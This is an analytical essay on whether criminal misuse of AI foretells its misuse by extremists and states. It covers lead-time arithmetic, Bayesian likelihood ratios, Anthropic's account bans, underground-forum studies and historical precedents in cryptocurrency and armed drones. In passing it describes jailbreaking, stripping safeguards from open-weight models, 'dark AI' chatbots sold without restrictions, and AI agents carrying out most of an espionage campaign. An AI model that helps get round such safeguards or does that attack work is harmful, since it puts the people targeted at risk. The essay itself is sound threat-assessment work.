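# Do criminal uses of AI give early warning of extremist and state misuse?

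## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Criminals, violent extremists and governments all misuse artificial intelligence (AI), and criminals are usually the easiest of the three to watch. Their fraud victims may complain to the police, they advertise tools on forums that researchers can read, and some of them end up in court. Analysts who work on terrorism or hostile states have therefore been inclined to treat crime as a leading indicator, meaning something observable that tends to change before the thing they want to predict.

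On 7 March 2026, a seller on a hacking forum advertised a service that, by the seller's account, uses AI to talk to people by phone and then rank them by how likely they are to fall for a scam. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, argues that violent extremists could use such tools for recruitment and harassment. An analyst who read the advertisement that week would have to judge whether extremists, a hostile government, or both were likely to use something similar within a year. If she warned her colleagues about every new criminal technique, they would soon stop listening, but if she never warned them, she might ignore the only early sign she would get.

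### Criminals, extremists and states

Criminal misuse here means using AI to break the law for money or personal gratification, without a political aim, as in fraud with a cloned voice. Extremist misuse is the use of AI by people or groups, including terrorist organisations, that support or commit violence for an ideological cause. For example, the Islamic State's Khorasan branch put out AI-generated news bulletins in 2024 to claim attacks. State misuse is the use of AI by a government, or by those acting for it, for hostile operations abroad or repression at home.

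These definitions sort acts by purpose, which is often the last thing investigators learn. States now hire criminals to do work that intelligence officers once did. Russian officers carried out 64% of recorded Russian hybrid incidents in Europe before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024, according to figures from the risk firm Dragonfly reported in Cole (2026), *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*. *The Proxy Problem*, written by Joe Caluori and Claudia Wallner in November 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, cites research on 172 people involved in Russian-sponsored operations. Of these people, 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, 26% had criminal records, and most took part for the money. Neither set of figures concerns AI, but both show that the person who commits an act may reveal little about the party that wanted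 it done.

The same thing happens online. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes state-linked actors as ordinary customers in the market for crime-as-a-service, where criminals rent out tools and skills. It also says that some criminals work for a state without knowing it. Such campaigns are usually called "hybrid warfare", but the term can't be used to decide where crime ends, because *Russia's hybrid warfare campaign in Europe* (Mills, 2026) finds that it has no universally accepted definition.

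Crime and extremism also overlap. According to Europol, child sexual exploitation, cyberattacks, extortion, murder and violent extremism are intertwined in the Com, a loose network of online communities. Neves reports that members of two well-known hacking groups, Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$, also belong to nihilistic extremist groups, whose violence stems more from hatred of society than from any political programme.

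This is a serious problem for anyone trying to measure who acts first. If the police record an attack in March as gang crime and learn in September that a foreign government paid for it, a carelessly compiled dataset would show criminals using the method six months before the state did, although only one attack took place. Caluori and Wallner compare the difficulty to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit depending on what the viewer expects, because organised-crime police see a gang, security services see a proxy, and neither sees both at once.

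### The technology in plain words

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and can write, translate, summarise or produce computer code. Related models make images, video and voices. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with tools, such as searching files or running programs, with limited human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives similar but fuller definitions.

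Developers try to prevent harmful use with safeguards. They filter a model's inputs and outputs, monitor how customers use it, and train it to refuse certain requests. Getting past these safeguards is called jailbreaking, and people still do it fairly often.

How visible misuse is depends largely on where the model runs. Most people reach a leading model through its developer's own service, so the developer can inspect suspicious activity and ban the account. Bans can matter a good deal. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that calls on an AI service while it runs, so attackers can no longer use it once the provider suspends them. Companies publish some of what they find in provider threat reports, which are among the main public sources on misuse.

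Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily than those of a model they reach through a company's service. Someone whom a company bans may therefore switch to an open-weight model and carry on, while seeming from the threat reports to have stopped. This shift of offending elsewhere after enforcement is called displacement.

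### Four claims that sound like one

The advice to watch criminals for early warning can rest on any of four claims, and an analyst should react differently to each. Criminals may act first (order). Extremists and states may learn from them (transmission). All three groups may be responding to the same new tool (common cause). Or outsiders may simply see the criminals first (visibility).

Order concerns only when each group starts using AI. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) asserts an order for one pair of groups, saying that organised criminals appeared to take up generative AI much faster than terrorists, whose use stayed ad hoc and experimental. A dependable order is enough for a forecast, even when nobody knows what causes it. But the gap between the two groups must be long enough to leave usable warning, which is the time left after subtracting the delay in discovering the criminal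 use and the time needed to respond. Order alone gives no reason to think that arresting the criminals would slow anyone else down.

Neves makes the stronger claim, transmission. He cites people who belong to both criminal and extremist circles and who promote AI tools for harassment and extortion in extremist channels. This is direct evidence of contact but weaker evidence of adoption, because an advertisement doesn't show how many people buy the tool or whether it works. If transmission is the main route, analysts should concentrate on the points of contact between criminals and extremists, which are part of what scholars call the crime-terror nexus. They should expect extremists with criminal associates to pick up a technique before other extremists do, and shutting down a criminal supplier would also protect against extremist misuse.

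Criminals and terrorists may adopt the same tool because of a common cause, without either group learning from the other. Broekaert and Clarke (2025), in *The Crime-Terror Nexus*, describe how cheap commercial drones and online instructions let terrorists and criminals each acquire armed drones on their own. Wells expects something similar with AI. As hundreds of millions of people get used to chatbots, more terrorists will use them too, and it will take careful analysis to tell deliberate innovation from ordinary habit. If adoption has a common cause like this, an analyst would do better to watch new model releases than to watch criminals. Criminal use would still be evidence that a tool works outside the laboratory, but it would not help much in predicting who will use it next.

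A common cause can also affect two groups at different times, making the first group's misuse look like a warning of the second's. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides the activity of a fraud community on the dark-web forum Dread into six stages. In the early stages, where people discuss capabilities and techniques, they mentioned AI even before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the two stages where fraudsters carry out the fraud and extract the money, the first mentions came 18 and 27 months after the release. Those two stages contain only eight AI mentions among more than 1,000 events, so one post could shift the dates. Still, a single release reached different parts of one community more than a year apart. A similar gap between fraudsters and terrorists might mean only that they had different uses for the tool.

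If criminal misuse appears first only because it is more visible, it may not come before extremist or state misuse. Neves notes that AI companies' published misuse reports deal mostly with cybercriminals. Europol warned in a 2025 assessment, quoted by SecurityWeek, that state-sponsored actors would pose as cybercriminals to conceal their origin and motives. Bengio and colleagues also caution that an increase in observed attacks could come from better detection. An analyst who suspects a visibility effect should therefore look for extremist or state use that is already under way, rather than assume that a criminal case precedes it.

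More than one of these claims can be true, and the mix may vary by technique. Dates of first sightings cannot separate order from visibility, because the criminal case would turn up first under either. Telling them apart requires independent evidence of what extremists and states were doing in the meantime, which outsiders tend to lack.

### Why criminals might lead, and why they might not

The most obvious reason to expect criminals to misuse AI before extremists and states do is money. Europol says that financial gain is the dominant motive for cyberattacks and that fraud is the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Profit also gives quick feedback. A fraudster can tell within days whether a new script brings in more money, while a propagandist may never find out whether a video won a recruit.

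Criminals are also numerous. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 (ransomware locks or steals a victim's data for ransom), and one drug market that police closed that year had more than 600,000 users. With so many people trying things, a few successes are enough for somebody to package a method and sell it. Wells describes organised criminals as pragmatists with few, if any, ideological limits on the technology they use, whereas some extremists have doctrinal objections to AI.

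The need for secrecy also holds extremists back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, observes that every experiment exposes a terrorist group to surveillance and infiltration. It adds that such groups usually adopt technology that is already on sale, in wide use, or proven by states and private industry. That fits the idea that terrorists adopt technology late, but fits less well with the idea that they follow criminals, who are not on that list.

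UNCCT and UNICRI, the United Nations bodies for counter-terrorism and for crime research, take the opposite view and describe terrorists as early adopters of emerging technologies. Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, repeats the description, though he finds most of their AI use still exploratory. Early adoption is plausible because, as Broekaert and Clarke explain in an essay for the Hudson Institute, terrorists work in a hostile environment and have to keep finding new advantages to survive. Part of the disagreement is about what "early" means, since a group can adopt a tool sooner than most of the public but later than fraudsters.

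There is more reason to doubt that criminal uses of AI give early warning of misuse by states. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found little sign that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Its main effect was in areas that were already heavily automated, such as social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. They argue that underground criminals lack the research money and skills to produce frontier techniques, which come mostly from academics, security companies and government services. They also note that the published cases of AI-assisted hacking almost always involve states or groups linked to them. If they are right, criminals trail states in the most technical kinds of attack, and an analyst who waits for criminals to use AI in such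 attacks will be warned too late.

Their study covers the cybercrime underground but not serious organised crime groups or states, and forum posts record only what people choose to discuss. Hughes and colleagues do credit criminals with inventiveness in adapting mature technology and building businesses around it. An extremist with little technical skill may need the ready-made services these businesses provide, while an intelligence agency can build its own. Criminals could therefore be ahead of such extremists but behind intelligence agencies.

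Criminals' aims also differ from those of extremists and states, so a technique that makes money in fraud may be useless to anyone else. Wells cites an analysis of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025, in which only about 2% of posts featured AI-generated content. The Khorasan branch's AI newsreaders did not become an established method either. He suggests that some terrorists may find their existing tools good enough. In that case, criminals can use a technique widely for years without extremists adopting it, and any warning of extremist use based on that technique will be false.

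Even if criminals use a particular technique before extremists do, their use gives early warning only if it appears much more often before extremist misuse than when no such misuse follows (a high likelihood ratio), and early enough for someone to act on it. The same test applies separately to misuse by states.

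## Setting the test and dating the evidence

An analyst can check the claim that criminals give early warning only once she has specified a technique, a target group and a time window, and she should write these down before she looks for results. For the AI phone service advertised to scammers in March 2026, she should specify AI that holds live phone conversations, violent extremist groups active in Europe, and the twelve months from 7 March 2026. If she predicted only that extremists would use "something similar before long", nearly anything that happened later would seem to confirm it, including a cloned voice in a propaganda video or a chatbot on a jihadist channel.

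She also has to decide whether adoption means a trial, in which someone in the group used the technique once, repeated use, which suggests that it was worth the trouble, or real harm, in which it helped to recruit, threaten or hurt somebody. A group may get from trial to harm in weeks or never get there, so the choice can change the answer. She must also apply the same standard to the criminals. The March advertisement would not count even as a trial, because it doesn't show that anyone used the technique. If she compared the date of a criminal advertisement with the date of an extremist attack, part of the criminals' apparent lead would be the time it takes to get from an offer to an attack.

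In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest a sentence pattern that makes such choices explicit: how many countable events happen in a specified period among specified subjects with a specified opportunity for harm? For the phone service, the question might be how many violent extremist groups in Europe that can buy an AI calling tool will use one at least twice for recruitment or harassment by 6 March 2027.

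Their own test case, on chatbots and self-harm, shows how much the result depends on which event is counted. They searched a public incident database and found two matching entries for 2024, covering two harms, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the twelve described individual cases and three described safety tests, so most of the total seems to come from the other three, which were composite accounts. Counting entries gives a sixfold rise, while counting harms gives a rise of at least five thousandfold. Mengesha and colleagues also tell analysts to abstain from giving a figure when its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, which may often be the right choice when estimating extremist use of AI.

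### Lead time and usable warning

Once the analyst has fixed the question, two subtractions give the quantities she needs:

lead time = date of first use by the target group − date of first criminal use

usable warning = lead time − delay in discovering the criminal use − time needed to respond

Suppose, with invented dates, that criminals first use a technique on day 0 and extremists first use it on day 270. Investigators take 170 days to discover the criminal use, and police and phone companies need another 120 days to put a defence in place. Although criminals used the technique nine months before extremists, the usable warning is 270 − 170 − 120 = −20 days, meaning the defence is ready 20 days after extremists first use the technique.

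The figure of 170 days is the mean reporting delay that *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives for 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Those vehicles crash on public roads, whereas criminals try to hide what they do, so the delay for a new criminal technique could easily be longer.

A further difficulty is that analysts rarely know when anyone first used a technique. They know when someone first noticed. What they measure is therefore

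apparent lead = true lead + delay in discovering the target group's use − delay in discovering the criminal use

If fraud victims complain within two months and investigators take fourteen months to find the extremist use, criminals will appear to lead by a year even if both groups started on the same day. This visibility effect can also make extremists appear to lead. They publish propaganda for people to see, so an AI-made video may be noticed within hours, while a fraud gang may use the same software undetected for months.

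A first sighting therefore gives only the latest date that use could have begun. It is safer to record a range for each group, from the last careful search that found nothing to the first sighting. If the ranges overlap, it is unknown which group began first. Where nobody has searched, the range has no start date, so Abraham and colleagues treat a harm with no recorded incidents as one that lacks evidence, not as one shown to be absent.

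### How far a signal should move a forecast

A warning can come in good time and still mean little. If criminals try nearly everything, the fact that they have tried a particular technique says almost nothing about whether extremists will. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 10% chance is 1 to 9:

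odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of later-misused techniques for which the signal appeared, divided by the corresponding share for techniques that were not misused within the chosen window.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 AI techniques, extremists misuse ten within the window, so the base rate is 10%. The signal is repeated criminal use, which appears beforehand for eight of those ten. The two columns differ only in how many of the other 90 techniques criminals also use repeatedly.

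| | Signal in 60% of cases without misuse | Signal in 20% of cases without misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, then misuse | 8 | 8 |
| Signal, no misuse | 54 | 18 |
| Chance of misuse after a signal | 8 in 62, or 13% | 8 in 26, or 31% |
| No signal, then misuse | 2 | 2 |
| No signal, no misuse | 36 | 72 |
| Chance of misuse after no signal | 2 in 38, or 5% | 2 in 74, or 3% |

With the 60% figure, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3, and the signal raises the forecast only from 10% to 13%. An analyst who issued a warning each time would be wrong 54 times for every eight times she was right. With the 20% figure, the ratio is 4 and the forecast rises to 31%, though misuse is still less likely than not. She would need a ratio of 9 to get from a base rate of 10% to even odds.

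When no signal appears, the same rule applies, using the shares of cases without a signal. The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 in the noisier case, which lowers the chance of misuse to 5%, and 0.2 ÷ 0.8 in the cleaner one, which lowers it to 3%. That is mildly reassuring if somebody was watching the criminals, though two of the ten misuses still come without warning.

The eight successes must also come early enough for someone to respond. If half come too late, the useful hit rate drops from 80% to 40%. In the cleaner case, that halves the likelihood ratio to 2, and the signal raises the probability to only 18%.

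Nobody has measured these shares for extremist or state misuse of AI, so an analyst has to estimate them and try a range of values. Expert judgment can be of limited help. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change one type of attack, then to estimate again after a discussion. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues call cybersecurity a potential early warning signal for AI risks in general, but advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

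Evidence also tends to arrive in several pieces, and their likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the pieces are independent, given what happens later. Suppose a company report, a newspaper story and a database entry all describe the same fraud, and each would deserve a ratio of 4 on its own. Multiplying the three ratios gives 64, which would raise a 10% chance to 88%. Because all three describe one fraud, they should count only once, and a single ratio of 4 raises the chance to 31%.

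Such echoes are common enough. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud a default business model, and four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline presenting it as the findings of a study. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose handling mixed evidence with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. An analyst can use one to record that three reports share an origin, so that she doesn't count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

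Whether 31% is high enough to act on depends on what the response costs and how much harm it would prevent. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those that wait may leave people exposed. A rough rule is to act when the probability exceeds the cost divided by the harm. If a defence costs a fifth as much as the harm it would prevent, it is worth having at 31% but not at 13%.

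### Why coming first proves little

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a stricter test than whether one thing happens before another. One series "Granger-causes" a second if its past improves a forecast that already uses the second series' own past and other available information. Despite the name, this tests prediction rather than causation. A falling barometer passes because it helps forecast storms, though it doesn't cause them. For AI misuse, the question would be whether last quarter's fraud improves a forecast of extremist use that already accounts for what extremists did last quarter and which new models came out. If it doesn't, tracking fraud adds nothing to the forecast, even if fraudsters always misuse AI before extremists do.

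Running the test properly requires a long series of dated events, which nobody has for extremist use of AI. The reasoning behind it can still help us avoid mistaking the effects of a common cause for early warning. *All the Pieces Matter!* found that AI mentions on the dark-web forum Dread averaged 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release and 29.1 per month after it. Mentions rose 79-fold in the hacking community but only 6.5-fold in the communities that discuss fraud techniques, partly because their members had already been discussing older forms of machine learning.

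A difference in group size can also produce a false lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals and 20 extremists each have a 1% chance per month of trying a new tool and getting noticed. The first criminal will almost certainly be noticed in the first month, and the first extremist, on average, in the fifth or sixth. An analyst who compares first sightings will conclude that criminals lead by more than four months, even though individuals in both groups are equally quick.

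In the Dread data, AI came up last in the two communities for carrying out fraud and extracting the money. These contain less than 5% of the posts and comments, so their long lags are partly to be expected. But if people there had mentioned AI as often as people in the fraud-technique communities did, they would have made about 30 mentions. They made eight, so some of the lag is probably real.

Choosing cases in hindsight is a bigger problem than any of these. In the invented table, an analyst who starts from known extremist misuse looks only at the ten techniques that extremists took up. She finds that criminals used eight of them first and reports a success rate of 80%. But she leaves out the techniques that criminals used and extremists didn't. Depending on whether there are 54 or 18 of those, the chance that extremist misuse follows criminal use is 13% or 31%.

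Real cases can just as easily be chosen to show that criminals lead states or that states lead criminals. Jackson and colleagues open with a criminal who in early 2025 used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month, and follow it with a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign, reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. They use the pair to show that attacks were becoming more autonomous, but a reader could easily take it as proof that criminals lead states by most of a year. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) dates the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model to July 2026, eight months after the state espionage campaign was reported. On that comparison, a state leads criminals. The two pairings differ in how much of the work the AI must do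 before a case counts, so the analyst has to define the technique before she looks at the dates.

The dates are not quite comparable either, because Jackson and colleagues date the extortion by when it happened and the espionage by when the AI company Anthropic reported it. A fair test would list everything criminals were doing with AI on a given day, including failures, and then follow each item for the length of the window.

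### What one company's bans can show

The largest public set of cases comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic banned others in that period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

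Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Because it adds these parts instead of multiplying them, an account can score well above zero with no known victim. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed. A high score is therefore good evidence of an attempt but weak evidence of harm.

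The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If the two halves contain similar numbers of accounts, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about seven points, so the rise reflects a real change. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves, but help with phishing fell by 8.6%, while help with listing the user accounts on a target's system, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%. Most accounts (69%) used Claude to build or obtain tools for attacks. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another within a network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set.

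Guru and colleagues read the rise as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but concede that better detection may have contributed. Better models may also have contributed, since the score includes the model's own contribution and could go up when a new Claude gives more help to the same people making the same requests. Guru and colleagues also state that the number of such actors is growing, but this is less well supported, because a sample chosen for its level of detail cannot show how many actors there are.

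The study cannot be used to calculate a lead time between groups, because it leaves out accounts that broke other rules, such as those on extremist propaganda, and the write-up does not divide the 832 accounts into criminals, extremists and states. It does show a problem with using the number of techniques as an indicator of risk. That measure would have ranked several low-risk accounts above the most serious case in the data, the state-sponsored espionage campaign, which reached the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques. The campaign stood out because its operators had linked the steps together so that the AI could carry them out by itself.

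The study also covers only one company's customers, and no one knows what share of all misuse they account for. Happe and colleagues note that neutral statistics on the use of language models are scarce. They cite May 2026 figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models, where American companies' models accounted for over 52% of use and Chinese companies' models for over 35%. These figures exclude people who use a developer's service directly, and they do not measure criminal use separately. But they show that much activity happens where Anthropic cannot see it.

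Threat reports from other AI companies have similar weaknesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, points out that company disclosures depend on how much a company invests in detection, mix harms prevented with harms done, and may use criteria that change over time. Hughes and colleagues add that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. A report's publication date shows only the latest date the misuse could have happened, and later papers can confuse the two dates. Guru and colleagues give November 2025 both as the month when Anthropic disrupted the espionage campaign and as the month when it reported the campaign.

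### Talk and practice on criminal forums

Researchers who read criminal forums can date every post and don't depend on what one company detects. But it is hard to tell whether a post about AI reflects a crime, a plan or idle conversation. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) examines a forum with over 3.5 million posts and nearly 300,000 users. It notes that members also discuss music and mental health, and that nobody knows how much of the activity concerns crime.

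Counts of AI-related posts are small. On Dread, a search for 32 terms across nine communities and eight years found 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total, and 62% of them were in the hacking community. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for the names of models without safety restrictions. The search collected 16,106 listings, of which 32 were relevant after filtering and checking, and about 20 of those promoted a product. Because the search could find only models whose names the researchers already knew, 32 listings is a minimum and cannot be used to calculate a share of all criminal trade.

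*All the Pieces Matter!* nevertheless concludes that fraudsters are rapidly, if unevenly, adopting generative AI. Its data show rapid growth in mentions of AI, which doesn't establish that use grew as well. In the communities that trade stolen card data, posts about AI drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts, which the researchers interpret as a response to novelty. In the hacking community, where AI was already familiar, posts about it drew no more comments than other posts.

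Hughes and colleagues, who are linked to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, went further by reading what people wrote. From the centre's archive they selected 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them by hand, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions. They drew some of the threads at random and picked others with an AI classifier. They found that the classifier favoured long discussions of AI-assisted programming, which were rare, so relying on its choices alone would have been badly misleading.

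"Dark AI" products, advertised as chatbots for criminals with the safeguards removed, attracted a lot of excitement and many requests for free access. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully to learn or to build working tools. People who claimed to have developed one such product wrote in 2024 that it was nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT and that users could get equal or better results elsewhere. An analyst who treated the advertisements and press coverage as evidence of adoption would have recorded a case of criminals going first when they had barely adopted the products. Many of the favourable accounts of programming with AI came from people describing their lawful jobs or hobbies.

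A fall in discussion can also be misread as a fall in use. Discussion of using AI to mass-produce web articles peaked early and then declined steadily, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped asking for advice because the method worked. Since mentions can also rise while a technique is failing, an analyst who dates adoption from the peak in discussion may date it too early for some techniques and too late for others.

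Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. They saw forum members take up Claude for programming on a large scale from January 2026, much as legitimate companies did, though mostly for ordinary software tasks within illegal businesses. Discussion of agents was mainly about dull administrative work and running bots. Criminals had therefore adopted AI programming tools by mid-2026 if the test is repeated use, but the forums offer little evidence that this led to a new kind of harm.

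Hughes and colleagues argue that the absence of evidence is informative because, if the tools had transformed hacking, people would be selling add-ons, guides and services for them, as they have with earlier innovations. This argument is persuasive for open forums, where sellers need publicity, but weaker for closed groups. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot see invitation-only communities or larger operations, that business may have moved to apps such as Telegram and Discord, and that successful users may have good reason to keep quiet. The people this evidence misses are also the most likely to work for a state.

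### Complaints, court files, incident databases and interviews

Police complaints record reports from victims rather than talk about using AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* cites FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud, with reported losses of over $893 million. But these totals include only cases where people realised they had lost money, reported it, and recognised that AI was involved, and victims may not recognise a good voice clone. If the public learns to suspect AI, complaints of AI-enabled fraud will rise even if fraudsters use it no more than before.

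Court files are more reliable for individual dates, since lawyers on both sides can challenge the evidence. But they are slow and cover only people whom police caught and prosecutors charged. Coverage also varies among the three groups. Fraudsters appear in ordinary criminal courts, governments may keep parts of terrorism cases secret, and intelligence officers seldom stand trial for operations their own state ordered. A timeline built from court records would tend to put criminals first for those reasons alone.

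Incident databases collect cases mainly from the news. The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach it, almost all of them from reports in English, and that journalists favour the surprising and the controversial. Abraham and colleagues add that a raw count mixes how often harm occurs, how widely people use the technology, and how likely anyone is to report it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how public interest can inflate the count at first and familiarity can later reduce it. News outlets around the world would report the first terrorist use of a cloned voice, but few would cover yet another fraud that used one. A news-based database may therefore record overt extremist acts sooner after they happen than it records crimes, but it may miss covert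 preparation entirely.

The remaining source is interviews with offenders, former members of extremist groups, or the police. Interviews can uncover private use that no company, forum or newspaper recorded, though often late, as with AI use by the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. People are poor judges of how much a tool helped them. Hughes and colleagues cite a trial in which software developers expected AI to speed up their work but took 19% longer with it. Offenders may also play down what they did in the hope of leniency, or exaggerate it to impress. Memory is weakest on dates, which are needed to calculate a lead time. If an interviewee recalls only that his group started using a chatbot "some time in 2024", the group could have started at any point in those twelve months, and criminals could have started before or after it.

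## Checking who adopted earlier technologies first

Extremists and hostile states have had generative AI for only a few years, which is too short a time to show a reliable order of adoption. Older technologies have a longer record. If criminals nearly always adopted them before extremists and states did, analysts would have some reason to expect the same of AI. If the order varied, they could at least look for the reasons.

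For each technology, the date that matters is the earliest well-documented use, not the first talk or advertisement.

### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency best supports the view that criminals adopt technologies first. Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send each other without a bank, began operating in 2009, and from 2011 customers of the online black market Silk Road used it to buy drugs. Jihadists were discussing it by April 2013. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Financing Terror Bit by Bit* describes a forum user who wrote about buying weapons with bitcoin but also pointed out how much technical skill it took.

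Fanusie (2018) told the US Congress that the first bitcoin appeal outsiders could firmly tie to a terrorist group came in 2016. A jihadist coalition in Gaza asked for $2,500 per fighter, and after a few weeks it had received two deposits worth a little over $500 in total. That puts criminals about five years ahead. The gap may be closer to three years, because the Combating Terrorism Center, writing before the Gaza appeal, mentions a few websites affiliated with terrorist organisations that already took bitcoin donations. Early reports are hard to trust, though, because swindlers often invent jihadist appeals to make money, as Fanusie warns. He counted an appeal only if an established jihadist outlet had promoted it.

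States also adopted bitcoin later than criminals did. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with using bitcoin to pay for some of the servers and web addresses behind their 2016 hacking of the Democratic Party.

Terrorists had practical reasons to delay using cryptocurrency. Fighters usually have to buy goods with cash, often in places with poor internet connections, and bitcoin's public record of transactions leaves a trail that unskilled users struggle to hide. The Islamic State also had less need of donors because it was raising an estimated $360 million a year from various taxes, according to RAND's *Are Terrorists Using Cryptocurrencies?* (2017). Wells attributes some of the delay to the public's slow adoption of cryptocurrency, which is a common-cause explanation.

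The RAND commentary also made a forecast that can be used to test whether technology spreads through criminal contacts. It argued that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, would probably adopt cryptocurrency early because it had associates in drug and other illicit markets in South America, and that it might then pass the expertise to other terrorist groups. Two years later, *Terrorist Use of Cryptocurrencies* (Dion-Schwarz, Manheim and Johnston, 2019), written by three of the commentary's four authors, found little evidence that terrorist organisations had adopted it, apart from some signs of fundraising. No cryptocurrency met all their needs for anonymity, ease of use, security, acceptance, reliability and volume. Hezbollah had the criminal contacts but apparently little need for cryptocurrency, since it had lost some of its criminal income, was relying more on Iranian money, and could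 use banks in Iran and Libya.

Terrorists did eventually adopt cryptocurrency. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, describes an appeal linked to the Islamic State's Khorasan branch that raised $5,000 in two weeks of June 2024. New cases of jihadist use now appear almost every week, according to HSToday's *Assessing the Current State of Terrorist Use of Cryptocurrency*. An analyst who predicted in 2011 that terrorists would use it within twelve months, and repeated the forecast every year, would have been wrong at least twice and probably four times before she was right. The use that proved her right would have been worth about $500.

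Nobody has shown that terrorists learned any of this from criminals. The jihadists on the 2013 forum were passing around YouTube videos and published research on bitcoin's anonymity, which anyone could find.

### Armed drones

Terrorists adopted armed drones before criminals did. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the Islamic State's first killing with a drone to October 2016, when a captured drone exploded and killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By spring 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria.

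On 20 October 2017, Mexican federal police stopped a stolen car in Guanajuato state and found a shop-bought drone with a bomb attached. Bunker and Sullivan (2017), in *Mexican Cartel Tactical Note #35*, treat this as the point when cartels began to arm drones, although prosecutors were still investigating whether the four men in the car belonged to a criminal group. They also list two earlier Islamic State incidents, in December 2015 and June 2016. The cartels were therefore 16 to 22 months behind Islamic State, if a single armed drone counts as adoption.

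The gap is longer if adoption means repeated use. Cartels have used armed drones since at least 2020, according to Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future*. A research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha counted 221 drone incidents in Mexico between 2021 and 2025, as DroneXL (2026) reports. These dates put the cartels three or four years behind the Islamic State. An analysis for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gives a longer lag, saying that cartels' drone programmes have historically trailed the world's leading innovators by five to ten years.

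The order reverses if unarmed drones count. Cartels have flown drones since 2010, mainly to smuggle drugs, and the Islamic State didn't arm any until several years later. But Hezbollah killed with drones before the Islamic State did. The Jamestown Foundation's *Reaping the Whirlwind* reports that a Hezbollah drone attack in September 2014 killed an estimated 23 Syrian rebels, and that the group's fleet included military models from Iran. To anticipate Hezbollah's drones, an analyst should have been watching Iran, its state sponsor.

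Bunker and Sullivan say the Islamic State's example "most certainly" contributed to the cartels' use of armed drones, but they don't trace any contact between the two. Bunker had warned in August 2014 that cartels might arm drones, more than a year before the earliest Islamic State incident he and Sullivan list, so the idea was available without the Islamic State's help. The evidence that criminals learned from insurgents is somewhat better for the bomb, which was of a type that the Colombian rebel group FARC had used and that had already spread to the Jalisco cartel.

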